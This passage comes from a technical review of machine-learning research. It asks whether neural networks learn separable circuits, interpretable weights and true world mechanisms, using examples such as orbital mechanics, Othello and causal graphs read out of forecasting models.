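Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the axes would change the function's output, so the network can't freely swap one set of axes for another, although it can for the vectors in its last layer. Individual neurons are therefore more likely to line up with features.

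The second change, a better attribution method, closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. Without extra training, circuits of plain neurons were then about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

These circuits are sparse in a weaker sense than those of Gao and colleagues. Arora and colleagues ablated only feed-forward neurons in this test, leaving the attention layers intact. The circuits also have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the behaviour. An ordinary model can thus use few neurons for a task, but with many interactions among them.

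In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of connections in ordinary models after training by approximating a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. In models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, this method needed fewer connections for a circuit of the same quality than other replacements that predicted text equally well. Rewriting the matrix exactly as a product of dense matrices did not give the same advantage. Some of the density of circuits in ordinary models therefore comes from how researchers represent the weights.

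### Can anyone explain a single weight?

A weight in a small circuit for one task may do something else in another task, so finding the circuit doesn't show that each of its weights has only one function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests weights one at a time on text from across the training distribution.

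They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules, in the form of Python functions, for when the weight matters. To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the original loss, $\Delta$ the increase from removing the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss after restoring it where rule $f$ applies, then

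$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta}.$$

They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover little. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring it where a good rule applies might reduce the increase to 0.0002, a recovery of 0.8, while restoring it everywhere else might reduce the increase only to 0.0009, a recovery of 0.1. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 0.75 where it applied and at most 0.25 where it did not. It also could not apply to more than half of all positions, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole increase without showing where the weight matters.

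The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires a reliably high average over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
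| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold. The first column shows why testing on new text matters. More than a tenth of the weights in dense models seem to follow a simple rule on the original text, but that rule fails on new text.

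Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed, so some of the weights that failed may have effects too small to measure. The dense models had hardly any high-impact weights. Their computation may still consist of separate parts, but a single weight is evidently the wrong unit for finding them.

### Mechanisms of the network and mechanisms of the world

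Together, these results suggest that ordinary pretraining separates some computations, but not into small sets of weights that people can easily read. How separate a computation looks depends heavily on the units researchers choose. Imposing sparsity seems to change how a network lays out a computation, and possibly which computation it learns.

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models compute in similar ways. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

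In Python, each open bracket needs a closing one, so the correct rule for ending a list is to count the brackets still open. Gao and colleagues found a sparse model that instead averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If a nested list has two open brackets, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but 0.02 after 100, even though both brackets are still open.

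The circuit therefore implies that the model will close one bracket where it should close two on long nested lists, and it does. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment can also make it close two where it should close one. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar shortcut.

This circuit is small, understandable and useful for predicting what the model will do. It is a mechanism of the network, but not of the process that produced the data. Tests of sufficiency and necessity cannot detect the difference, because they compare a circuit with the network's own output and not with that process. For example, a single weight from ski lifts to temperature would pass both tests, even though ski lifts don't affect temperature.

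Some circuits match an outside description. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons in Llama and picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into groups for Dallas, Texas, capitals, states, and producing a capital or the word "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

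This is evidence of recovery in sense (c) for the intermediate step from city to state. However, the steps are facts that the model looks up, and the relation between Dallas and Texas is not causal. Showing that a network contains a causal mechanism would require the same kind of intervention and an independently established causal model.

The tools for finding circuits can introduce errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a method that replaces a network's feed-forward layers with sparse features. In a toy network whose true logic was known, the method could rewrite a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step calculations. The replacement gave the right outputs but hid the intermediate steps, which are what circuit researchers are trying to find.

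### Specialisation by domain

A network might also be modular at a much larger scale, with different parts for different kinds of problem. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, none of which has modules built in. It uses 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning.

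For each task, they found the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Grouping tasks by their shared neurons, without using the domain labels, largely recovered the four domains.

They then disrupted the most important neurons for one task and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5% when they were in different domains. Disrupting language neurons had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on everything else by less than 0.5%. The separation was weaker for physical and social reasoning, where accuracy fell about four times as much within the domain as outside it.

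Shared neurons alone can be misleading, because tasks can share neurons before a network has learned anything. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) measured this overlap while training a 410-million-parameter model from scratch. When all the weights were still random, two closely related grammar tasks already shared about 15% of their top neurons, 3.6 times the baseline for similar tasks. The overlap rose above 50% within about 80 training steps. Training therefore strengthened a pattern that the architecture and the wording of the tasks had already produced.

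This is less of a problem for Han and colleagues' accuracy results, since a random network has no abilities that could be disrupted. They also found that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If similar vocabulary explained the whole pattern, GPT-2 should have separated those too.

Still, physical reasoning is a domain, not a mechanism. Its tasks include buoyancy, elasticity and temperature, which follow different physical laws. The domain looks like a module because these tasks share neurons, but that overlap could just as well count against modularity if we expect a separate part for each law.

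It is also a weaker kind of modularity than the ability to use one part alone, because disrupting a domain's top neurons shows that they are necessary, not that they are sufficient. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tested sufficiency in mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers whose feed-forward layers consist of many small networks called experts. In these models, a router chooses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token.

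With ordinary training, the experts mostly specialised in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation rather than in subjects such as mathematics and biology. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy on two broad knowledge tests by about 10 percentage points, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 15.

The EMO model has the same architecture and training data but one extra constraint. For each document, the router averages its expert scores over all the tokens, selects a pool of experts, and routes every token only to experts in that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with different sizes. Groups of experts for subjects such as mathematics and code emerged even though nobody labeled the documents by subject. Keeping only 25% or 12.5% of the experts lowered scores by only about 1 or 3 points,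 respectively.

When using all its experts, EMO did about as well as the ordinary model, though it scored slightly lower on four of five sets of benchmarks. This comparison is close to a fair test of the constraint view. Here the constraint produced groups of experts that work alone, rather than experts that work only together.

The constraint also led the experts to specialise by subject, because words in the same document usually share one. Training an expert for each causal mechanism this way would require data grouped by mechanism, which document boundaries do not provide.

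## Do pretrained models carry the mechanism to new tasks?

A network can contain a part that matches a mechanism and still not use it when it learns a new task. Recovery in sense (d) requires the network to use the mechanism across tasks, just as Newton's law of gravitation applies to tides and falling apples as well as orbits. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests whether it does.

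The probe starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if the data could have come from any function, no learning algorithm beats another on average. So a learner that generalises well from a few examples must favour some functions over others. If a model has learned the true state of a system in pretraining, it should favour functions of that state. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each of many small datasets built from the state.

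### Two scores, worked on four inputs

Suppose a walker starts on square 1 of a line. R moves it one square to the right and S leaves it where it is. The sequences R and RS both end on square 2, while RR and RRS both end on square 3, so these four inputs lead to two states. To make a dataset, we assign each square an output of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. We then show the model the outputs for R and RRS and ask it to predict the outputs for all four sequences.

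If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \text{same state}\big],$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \text{different states}\big].$$

The first measures whether the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and the second measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states. In the table, $a$ is the output shown for R and $b$ is the output shown for RRS.

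| How the learner generalises | R | RS | RR | RRS | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By square | a | a | b | b | 1 | 0.5 |
| By last move | a | b | a | b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | – | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even the ideal learner in the first row has a D-IB of only 0.5, because the two squares get the same output half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. On such a scale, the coin-tosser would have an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is also high.

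A planet's state varies continuously, so Vafa and colleagues use a continuous version of the test. They measure how similar the model's predictions for two inputs are across many fine-tuned copies, then compare this with the same measure for an "oracle", a simple learner that is given the true state. If the model generalises by the state, its predictions should be similar for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle's.

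### Good orbits and bad forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and gave each bin its own token. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, it predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay put.

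The probe used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a random linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. Given the true forces for 1% of the observations in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The oracle did well with the same labels, although it only looked up the two most similar known states.

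In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the model's force predictions followed. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, which they call galaxies. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance $r$. The search found the correct law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

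Vafa and colleagues interpret this as the model behaving as if it constructed a new law for each sample. But the odd formulas may simply come from noise in the predictions. Each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 predictions from the same test set, so there was no systematic difference between galaxies for a model to respond to. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly noise, a new draw will produce a new formula. The five results are good evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law, but they only weakly support the claim that it applied five other laws.

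### Can orbits reveal a planet's mass?

The force also depends on the planet's own mass, which a planet's path barely reveals. If $M$ is the sun's mass and $m$ the planet's, the planet's acceleration is

$$\frac{F}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{GM}{r^2},$$

so $m$ cancels. Suppose Jupiter took the Earth's place and followed the same orbit. The force on it would be 318 times as strong. If the simulation included the planet's pull on the sun, the year would get about four hours shorter, but a very slightly heavier sun would have the same effect. The sun would also wobble by about 0.001 AU, which is a fifteenth of the width of one bin. Jupiter is about as heavy as the heaviest simulated planets, and Vafa and colleagues describe the sun's movements as negligible. They also left out the pull of the planets on one another, which in the real solar system is another clue to their masses.

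A perfect predictor of these orbits would therefore have had almost no information about planetary masses. How much this matters differs between the experiments:

- In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1. The planet's mass cancels, and the model only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and falls with the square of the distance. The failure here is fair evidence against the model.
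- In the larger test, they put two labelled forces from every test orbit into the training data. Since $Fr^2$ is constant along an orbit, one of these is enough to work out the rest. But the model met the labels during fine-tuning and had to remember a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits, whereas the oracle received the masses as inputs. This test partly measures memory.
- They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass circling their common centre. The heavier body then traces the smaller orbit, so the positions do reveal both masses. The search returned $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong.

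So the missing mass weakens the most quoted result, the five strange laws, but it cannot explain the other two failures.

A different architecture trained on different data did better. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on 30 years of real trajectories of the Sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the network, along with the masses of the bodies. The data helped because a moon's orbit reveals the mass of its planet. The network was also designed to compute a force for each pair of bodies and, as Vafa and colleagues note, to follow Newton's laws of motion, whereas a transformer has to discover both.

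### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines how little extra structure a transformer would need and traces the failure to three missing biases.

The first is spatial smoothness. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data that bins such as 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its vector in the trained model released by Vafa and colleagues. The $R^2$ was about 0.86, and a circular orbit decoded with the probe appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

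Experiments with sine waves showed how the number of bins affects this map. If $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens, then

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, improvement slowed as the data grew, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot.

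Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker", since a model that can't work out distances can't work out gravity. But with an $R^2$ of 0.86, the linear probe's typical error is 37% of the spread in the coordinates, while the model's predictions had errors below 1%. The model must therefore have held accurate positions in some form that a linear probe on the token vectors misses. The poor map is a plausible reason why fine-tuning on a few forces went badly, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the information.

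The obvious fix is to feed in the coordinates as plain numbers and train the network to minimise squared error. This creates a second problem: small errors build up when the model continues an orbit from its own predictions. The simulated planet often ended up in the sun or flew off to infinity. To make the model more stable, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous inputs beat tokens at every data size they tried. Without noise, continuous inputs could do worse than tokens on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better.

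The third bias is temporal locality. In Newtonian mechanics, the current position and the one just before it are enough to predict the next. Liu and colleagues therefore compared a model whose context held only the last two positions with one whose context held the last 100. They used linear probes to look in the activations for the strength and components of the force, and for the parameters of the ellipse (its two axes and a vector that points to the planet's closest approach to the sun).

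| Positions the model can see | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long context produces a Keplerian one. The Keplerian model fits a curve to past points and extends it. It also predicted better over long stretches, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

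The force result is partly built into the task. For a small time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\,\vec a_t,$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1 with the time step that Liu and colleagues used, 0.2. If it is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199), moving on in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Its true next position is (0.980, 0.199). The difference of −0.040, divided by $\Delta t^2 = 0.04$, gives an acceleration of about −1, which is the gravitational pull. A good predictor with only two positions to work from has to compute something very close to this. It would be more surprising if a probe did not find it.

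All their orbits also had the same sun, and the planet's mass played no part, so the "force" was a fixed function of position. This avoids the problem of unknown masses but makes the task easier. They probed the model but did not repeat the test of adapting it to new tasks, so they have evidence for sense (b), but whether the Newtonian model would pass in sense (d) is still open. The repaired models are also not strictly next-token predictors, since they output coordinates instead of probabilities.

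### Is an ellipse a failure?

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that the Keplerian model is a legitimate world model. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, probably by extending a familiar curve. For a single task, several descriptions can be equally good.

That is right for these orbits. If the sun is fixed and its position is known, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and these determine the force. The conversion also works in reverse. Either description is enough to predict all of the planet's future motion, and the training loss gives no reason to prefer Newton's.

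A model that applies Newton's law and one that fits a curve to past positions make different predictions after a disturbance. Suppose a rocket engine raises a planet's speed by 10% while it is on a circular orbit of radius 1. The new orbit is an ellipse with a semi-major axis of about 1.27. Newton's law still holds, so a model that applies it to the last two positions can treat this like any other orbit once both positions come after the boost. At that point, a curve fitted to the last 100 positions would still be based mostly on the old circle. In this report's terms, the law is a mechanism and the ellipse is one of its consequences under particular starting conditions. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that applies the law can cope with cases far outside its training data, and a simulated boost would be an easy way to test this.

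The proposed remedies are slightly inconsistent. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* states that the key is a few simple assumptions, not more data or larger models, but the first remedy Liu lists is more varied tasks, which would change the data. Liu's reason is that ellipses are useless for chaotic systems, while Newton's laws cover those too. Limiting every part of a model to a short context would hurt performance on language or video, where distant events matter, so Liu would rather have only some of the attention heads work locally.

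### A line of squares and a board game

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to two systems with distinct states. One was a walker on a line of five squares, like the walker above but also able to move left. The other was Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The models received only lists of moves. After pretraining, each model's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

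The table gives R-IB and D-IB before and after pretraining. "Before" means a network that started from random weights and learned the same small tasks. Four of the five architectures are recurrent or related to recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one step to the next.

| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
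| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, pretraining improved scores in almost every case, but the transformer still scored lowest. Scores were high when the line had two squares and fell as it grew. On Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for every architecture, although some of the high values before pretraining mean little. The untrained RNN, for example, scored 0.23 and 0.99, much like the coin-tosser. Pretraining did not improve either score for the transformer.

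The Othello scores also depend a lot on the size of the fine-tuning dataset. The pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36 with 10 examples, and an R-IB of 0.58 and a D-IB of 0.85 with 500. A pair of scores from one dataset size is therefore a rough description of a model's bias.

Pretraining helped when the new task was a natural question about the board. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at telling which colour had more discs, and from 86% to 97% at telling which half of the board held more black discs. So the model carried something useful about the board to new tasks, even though it did not generalise strictly by the board. Models with better probe scores tended to do better on these questions, though the comparison covers only a handful of models.

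Vafa and colleagues then investigated what the models use to generalise instead. The three middle squares on the line of five all allow the same moves, and two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. The pretrained transformer distinguished pairs with the same legal moves less well than pairs with different ones (0.46 against 0.63 on Othello, and 0.63 against 0.71 on the line). All five architectures showed this gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the Othello board, it often gave some discs the wrong colour but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

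### What the Othello model knows about the board

Earlier work had made Othello a popular example of the opposite conclusion. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues, followed by Neel Nanda and colleagues, reported that a transformer trained on Othello moves had an internal representation of the board. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports that both groups could also control which moves the model predicted by editing this representation. This is evidence of recovery in senses (b) and (c). How well probes for such a representation work depends on how the board is described. Vafa and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues got different results when they described each square relative to whose turn it was.

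Other studies have found less orderly mechanisms inside models. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that an Othello model had learned "a bag of heuristics", and work by Nikankin and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about arithmetic. A heuristic is a rule that covers some cases. For addition, one rule might get the last digit right and another the rough size of the answer, and together they often determine the sum without carrying a digit. In familiar cases, many such rules can combine to produce a readable board or a correct answer.

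The results are compatible if the board is present in the network but some of it is less prominent. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why that would happen. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on the next legal moves, so nothing in the immediate prediction rewards the model for tracking them. They identify three routes by which training can shape what a network represents at a given position in the sequence:

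- Direct learning. The feature helps to predict the next token from that position.
- Pre-caching. Later positions read the feature through attention, so their errors train it as well.
- Circuit sharing. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at move 30 also appears at move 12.

They split the training signal into these parts at each step and measured how much each one contributed to the representation of the Othello board. Direct learning contributed strongly for squares that matter for the next move, but its contribution for other squares was indistinguishable from zero. The other two routes still pushed the network to represent those other squares. Probes could therefore read both kinds of square, but they read the relevant ones better, and the gap widened in the deeper layers.

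That last detail may explain the bias that Vafa and colleagues found. Fine-tuning probably relies most on the features that are prominent in the final layers, which are closest to the next-token prediction. A model could then represent the board accurately in its middle layers and still generalise based on which moves are legal. If so, fine-tuning from a middle layer should improve the probe scores, which would be simple to test.

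Rofin and colleagues also blocked pre-caching in small models trained on children's stories. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well as before. So pre-caching matters for coherent text, but simple grammar can develop without it. In Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary pretrained language model, they removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that affected one much more than the other were more often about code or other formal text. These measurements come from a model that was already trained, so they are weaker evidence about how the features arose.

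### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* describes a case simple enough to work out exactly. A walker moves up, down, left or right on a grid and must reach a given endpoint after 20 steps. Its position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict its whole future. Predicting only the next step requires less information. In one version, obstacles leave only "up" and "down" available at three squares. The probabilities of these moves are the same at each square, but the walker's future after that differs.

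Small transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and after the first attention layer they represented the three squares separately. Attention gives each past move about the same weight, and the vectors for the four moves point in different directions, like the points of a compass. After the moves up, up and right, the average is therefore one third right and two thirds up. The network also tracks the number of steps, which together with this average determines the position. Models trained with different endpoints and obstacles had nearly the same representation at this stage, and only later layers turned it into predictions for each model's version of the task.

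Sixty recurrent networks reached the same loss but mixed the position with other information. This is a little surprising, because a recurrent network has to carry the position forward in its state, whereas a transformer has access to all the earlier moves. A transformer apparently keeps the position because averaging the moves takes little computation. As with the factored representations of hidden processes, models with different internal representations can reach the same loss, and the architecture affects which representation they learn.

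The experiments did not test any change in the data, so it is unknown whether these coordinates would help on a new grid or a longer walk. The walking task is also an easy case, because every token specifies exactly how the hidden position changes. In Othello, a single move can flip discs in several directions, and the network has to compute which directions.

Systems trained on objectives other than next-token prediction can also perform well despite learning poor dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to control simulated objects such as a pole balanced on a cart. Some earned high rewards even though their internal forecasts became inaccurate within a few steps. When one system had to plan using only its internal forecasts, the versions trained from images of the pole or of a swinging pendulum lost much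 of their reward.

### From toy models to large language models

The orbit and Othello models show that a network can predict extremely well and still not generalise according to the state that produced its data. They don't show how often this happens in large language models, which differ in ways that matter here. A language model trains on thousands of kinds of problem, which by Liu's argument should favour descriptions that work for many of them. Its training data also includes Newton's law and worked solutions, and it can reason step by step before it answers.

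Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet around a sun and ten values of an unnamed quantity, the size of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most results were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law for any of the three models.

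This version of the test can be solved without knowing the planet's mass, because the examples come from the same orbit. In the prompt that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet starts about 27.0 units from the sun, with a value of $2.91\times10^{-5}$, and ends about 25.6 units away. The inverse-square law gives a final value of $2.91\times10^{-5}\times(27.0/25.6)^2 \approx 3.2\times10^{-5}$. Someone who suspected that the values were forces could fill in all 440 blanks with one short formula. The models evidently did not identify the values as forces, or did not apply the formula consistently. But the test covered only five solar systems, and its models are far behind those of late 2026.

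Some evidence suggests that language models come to represent physical quantities as they process data. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave language models the history of a physical system and had them predict how it would continue. With more history, the forecasts improved and the models' activations correlated more strongly with quantities such as energy. But since energy depends on position and speed, a network that only extrapolated a curve might show such correlations too.

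In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a newer kind of test, a language model has to infer the law of an unfamiliar world, write it as a short program, and explain it in words. The benchmark checks the program against simulated trajectories, and another language model grades the explanation. In one printed answer, the model described an attraction that falls off as $1/r$, as gravity would in a two-dimensional world. A model that only recited Newton's law would have written $1/r^2$.

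The answer also included the name of the relevant equation from mathematical physics, so the model probably matched the data to something in its training text. Such matching does carry a mechanism to a new problem, but it may depend as much on explicit reasoning and later training as on next-token pretraining. To separate these influences, researchers could run the full inductive bias probe on large models with public weights, comparing each model right after pretraining with its finished version.

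## Does a graph read out of a trained model show causes or correlations?

A biologist may not care whether a network carries a mechanism to new tasks, as long as it yields a correct graph of which genes regulate which. But any network yields some graph, because any table of attention weights or attributions has largest entries. A good match with a known graph also has several dull explanations, and each of these controls tests one of them:

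| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| An untrained network of the same design | The architecture or the input format produces the match |
| Correlation or regression on the same data | A much simpler method finds the same links |
| A null graph, made by rewiring the known graph at random while each variable keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links | The readout only finds which variables have many links |
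| Shuffled data or labels | The scoring procedure rewards noise |
| Simulated data with a known hidden common cause | The readout takes confounding for causation |
| Experiments that set variables from outside | The links hold only while nobody intervenes |

The null graph matters because a readout can beat chance just by identifying the targets with many links. Suppose there are 10 regulators and 100 possible targets. Ten popular targets have links from 8 regulators each, and the other 90 have a link from just one. A readout that gives every pair with a popular target a high score, regardless of the regulator, has an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. It would also score 0.72 against every rewired graph, which shows that it contains no information about which regulators control which targets.

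Only the last two controls can expose a hidden common cause. In the cold-front example, the false link from fuel orders to cold weather is absent from an untrained network and disappears when the data are shuffled. The same would be true of a real link, so those two checks can't distinguish them.

Leaving out a true cause can also improve a forecast. *Causal Local States* (2026) points out that links differ greatly in how much they help prediction, and that the best structure for forecasting from limited data need not be the causal graph. Suppose a cause and the noise both have variance 1, and the cause's true weight is 0.05. Including the cause lowers the squared error by 0.0025, but estimating its weight from 100 observations adds about 0.01. The forecast is better without it until there are about 400 observations.

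### A graph from the weights of a forecaster

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, applied controls like these to a promising result of their own. They had trained Mamba, a relative of recurrent networks, to predict the next step of a time series. They then read a graph from the weights:

$$S = |W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}|.$$

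$W_{\text{in}}$ turns the variables into hidden values, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns them into forecasts. In the graph read out from these matrices, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the supposed strength of the link from variable $j$ to variable $i$. On simulated linear series, the large entries matched the true links well. Adding data from interventions seemed to help this readout more than it helped regression, with $p<10^{-5}$ in all 12 settings.

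The first control replaced Mamba with a linear network, which did as well or better on all six kinds of simulated data. With ten randomly linked variables, for example, the linear network's AUROC was 0.99 and Mamba's was 0.93. On a small chaotic system, the scores were 0.94 and 0.52, respectively.

The second was Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. On short series of 150 or 300 steps, the network recovered the graph better than the best tuned regression in 6 of 48 runs and never forecast better. Because the network was again not a strong forecaster, these runs are a poor test of whether strong forecasters find causes.

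The table gives AUROC on less artificial data, namely Lorenz-96 (a simulated weather-like system with known equations) and six real climate indices. The "lagged network" is a version that receives several past steps as separate inputs.

| Method | Lorenz-96 | Climate, 6 reference links | Climate, 3 reference links |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Granger test | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
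| Lasso | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Lagged network | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Mamba weights | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The climate columns differ because the first reference list included links in both directions between two measures of El Niño, one of which is essentially the other with its sign reversed. Removing links that were true by definition moved the Granger test from first place to last and Mamba from fourth to first. Only three of the 30 possible links remained in the list, so neither ranking means much.

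The advantage from interventions mostly came from sample size. The original comparison added interventional data to the observational data, so the interventional arm had more data. Compared with observational series of the same total length, the gain in AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.05. An earlier check had raised the number of random seeds from 5 to 20, which made the result look more certain but did not reveal the difference in sample size.

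The kind of intervention mattered too. The original experiments overwrote a variable with a new random number at every step. When Lade and colleagues held it constant instead, the network's advantage over Lasso was significant in only 3 of 12 settings and averaged 0.002. They call the random version non-standard, but random assignment is a valid intervention in Pearl's sense. The problem is that the overwritten values were also forecasting targets, and past data can't predict random numbers. With ten variables, this lowered the AUROC of Lasso, which fits each variable separately, by 0.19. The network, which shares weights between variables, did better. The ordinary Granger test also did better than Lasso, and its gain of 0.095 with 30 variables was larger than the network's at any size.

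The network's remaining advantages are modest. In one setting with mild nonlinearity, it beat the best regression by 0.12 on average. It also gained somewhat more than Lasso from extra observational data and tolerated corrupted targets.

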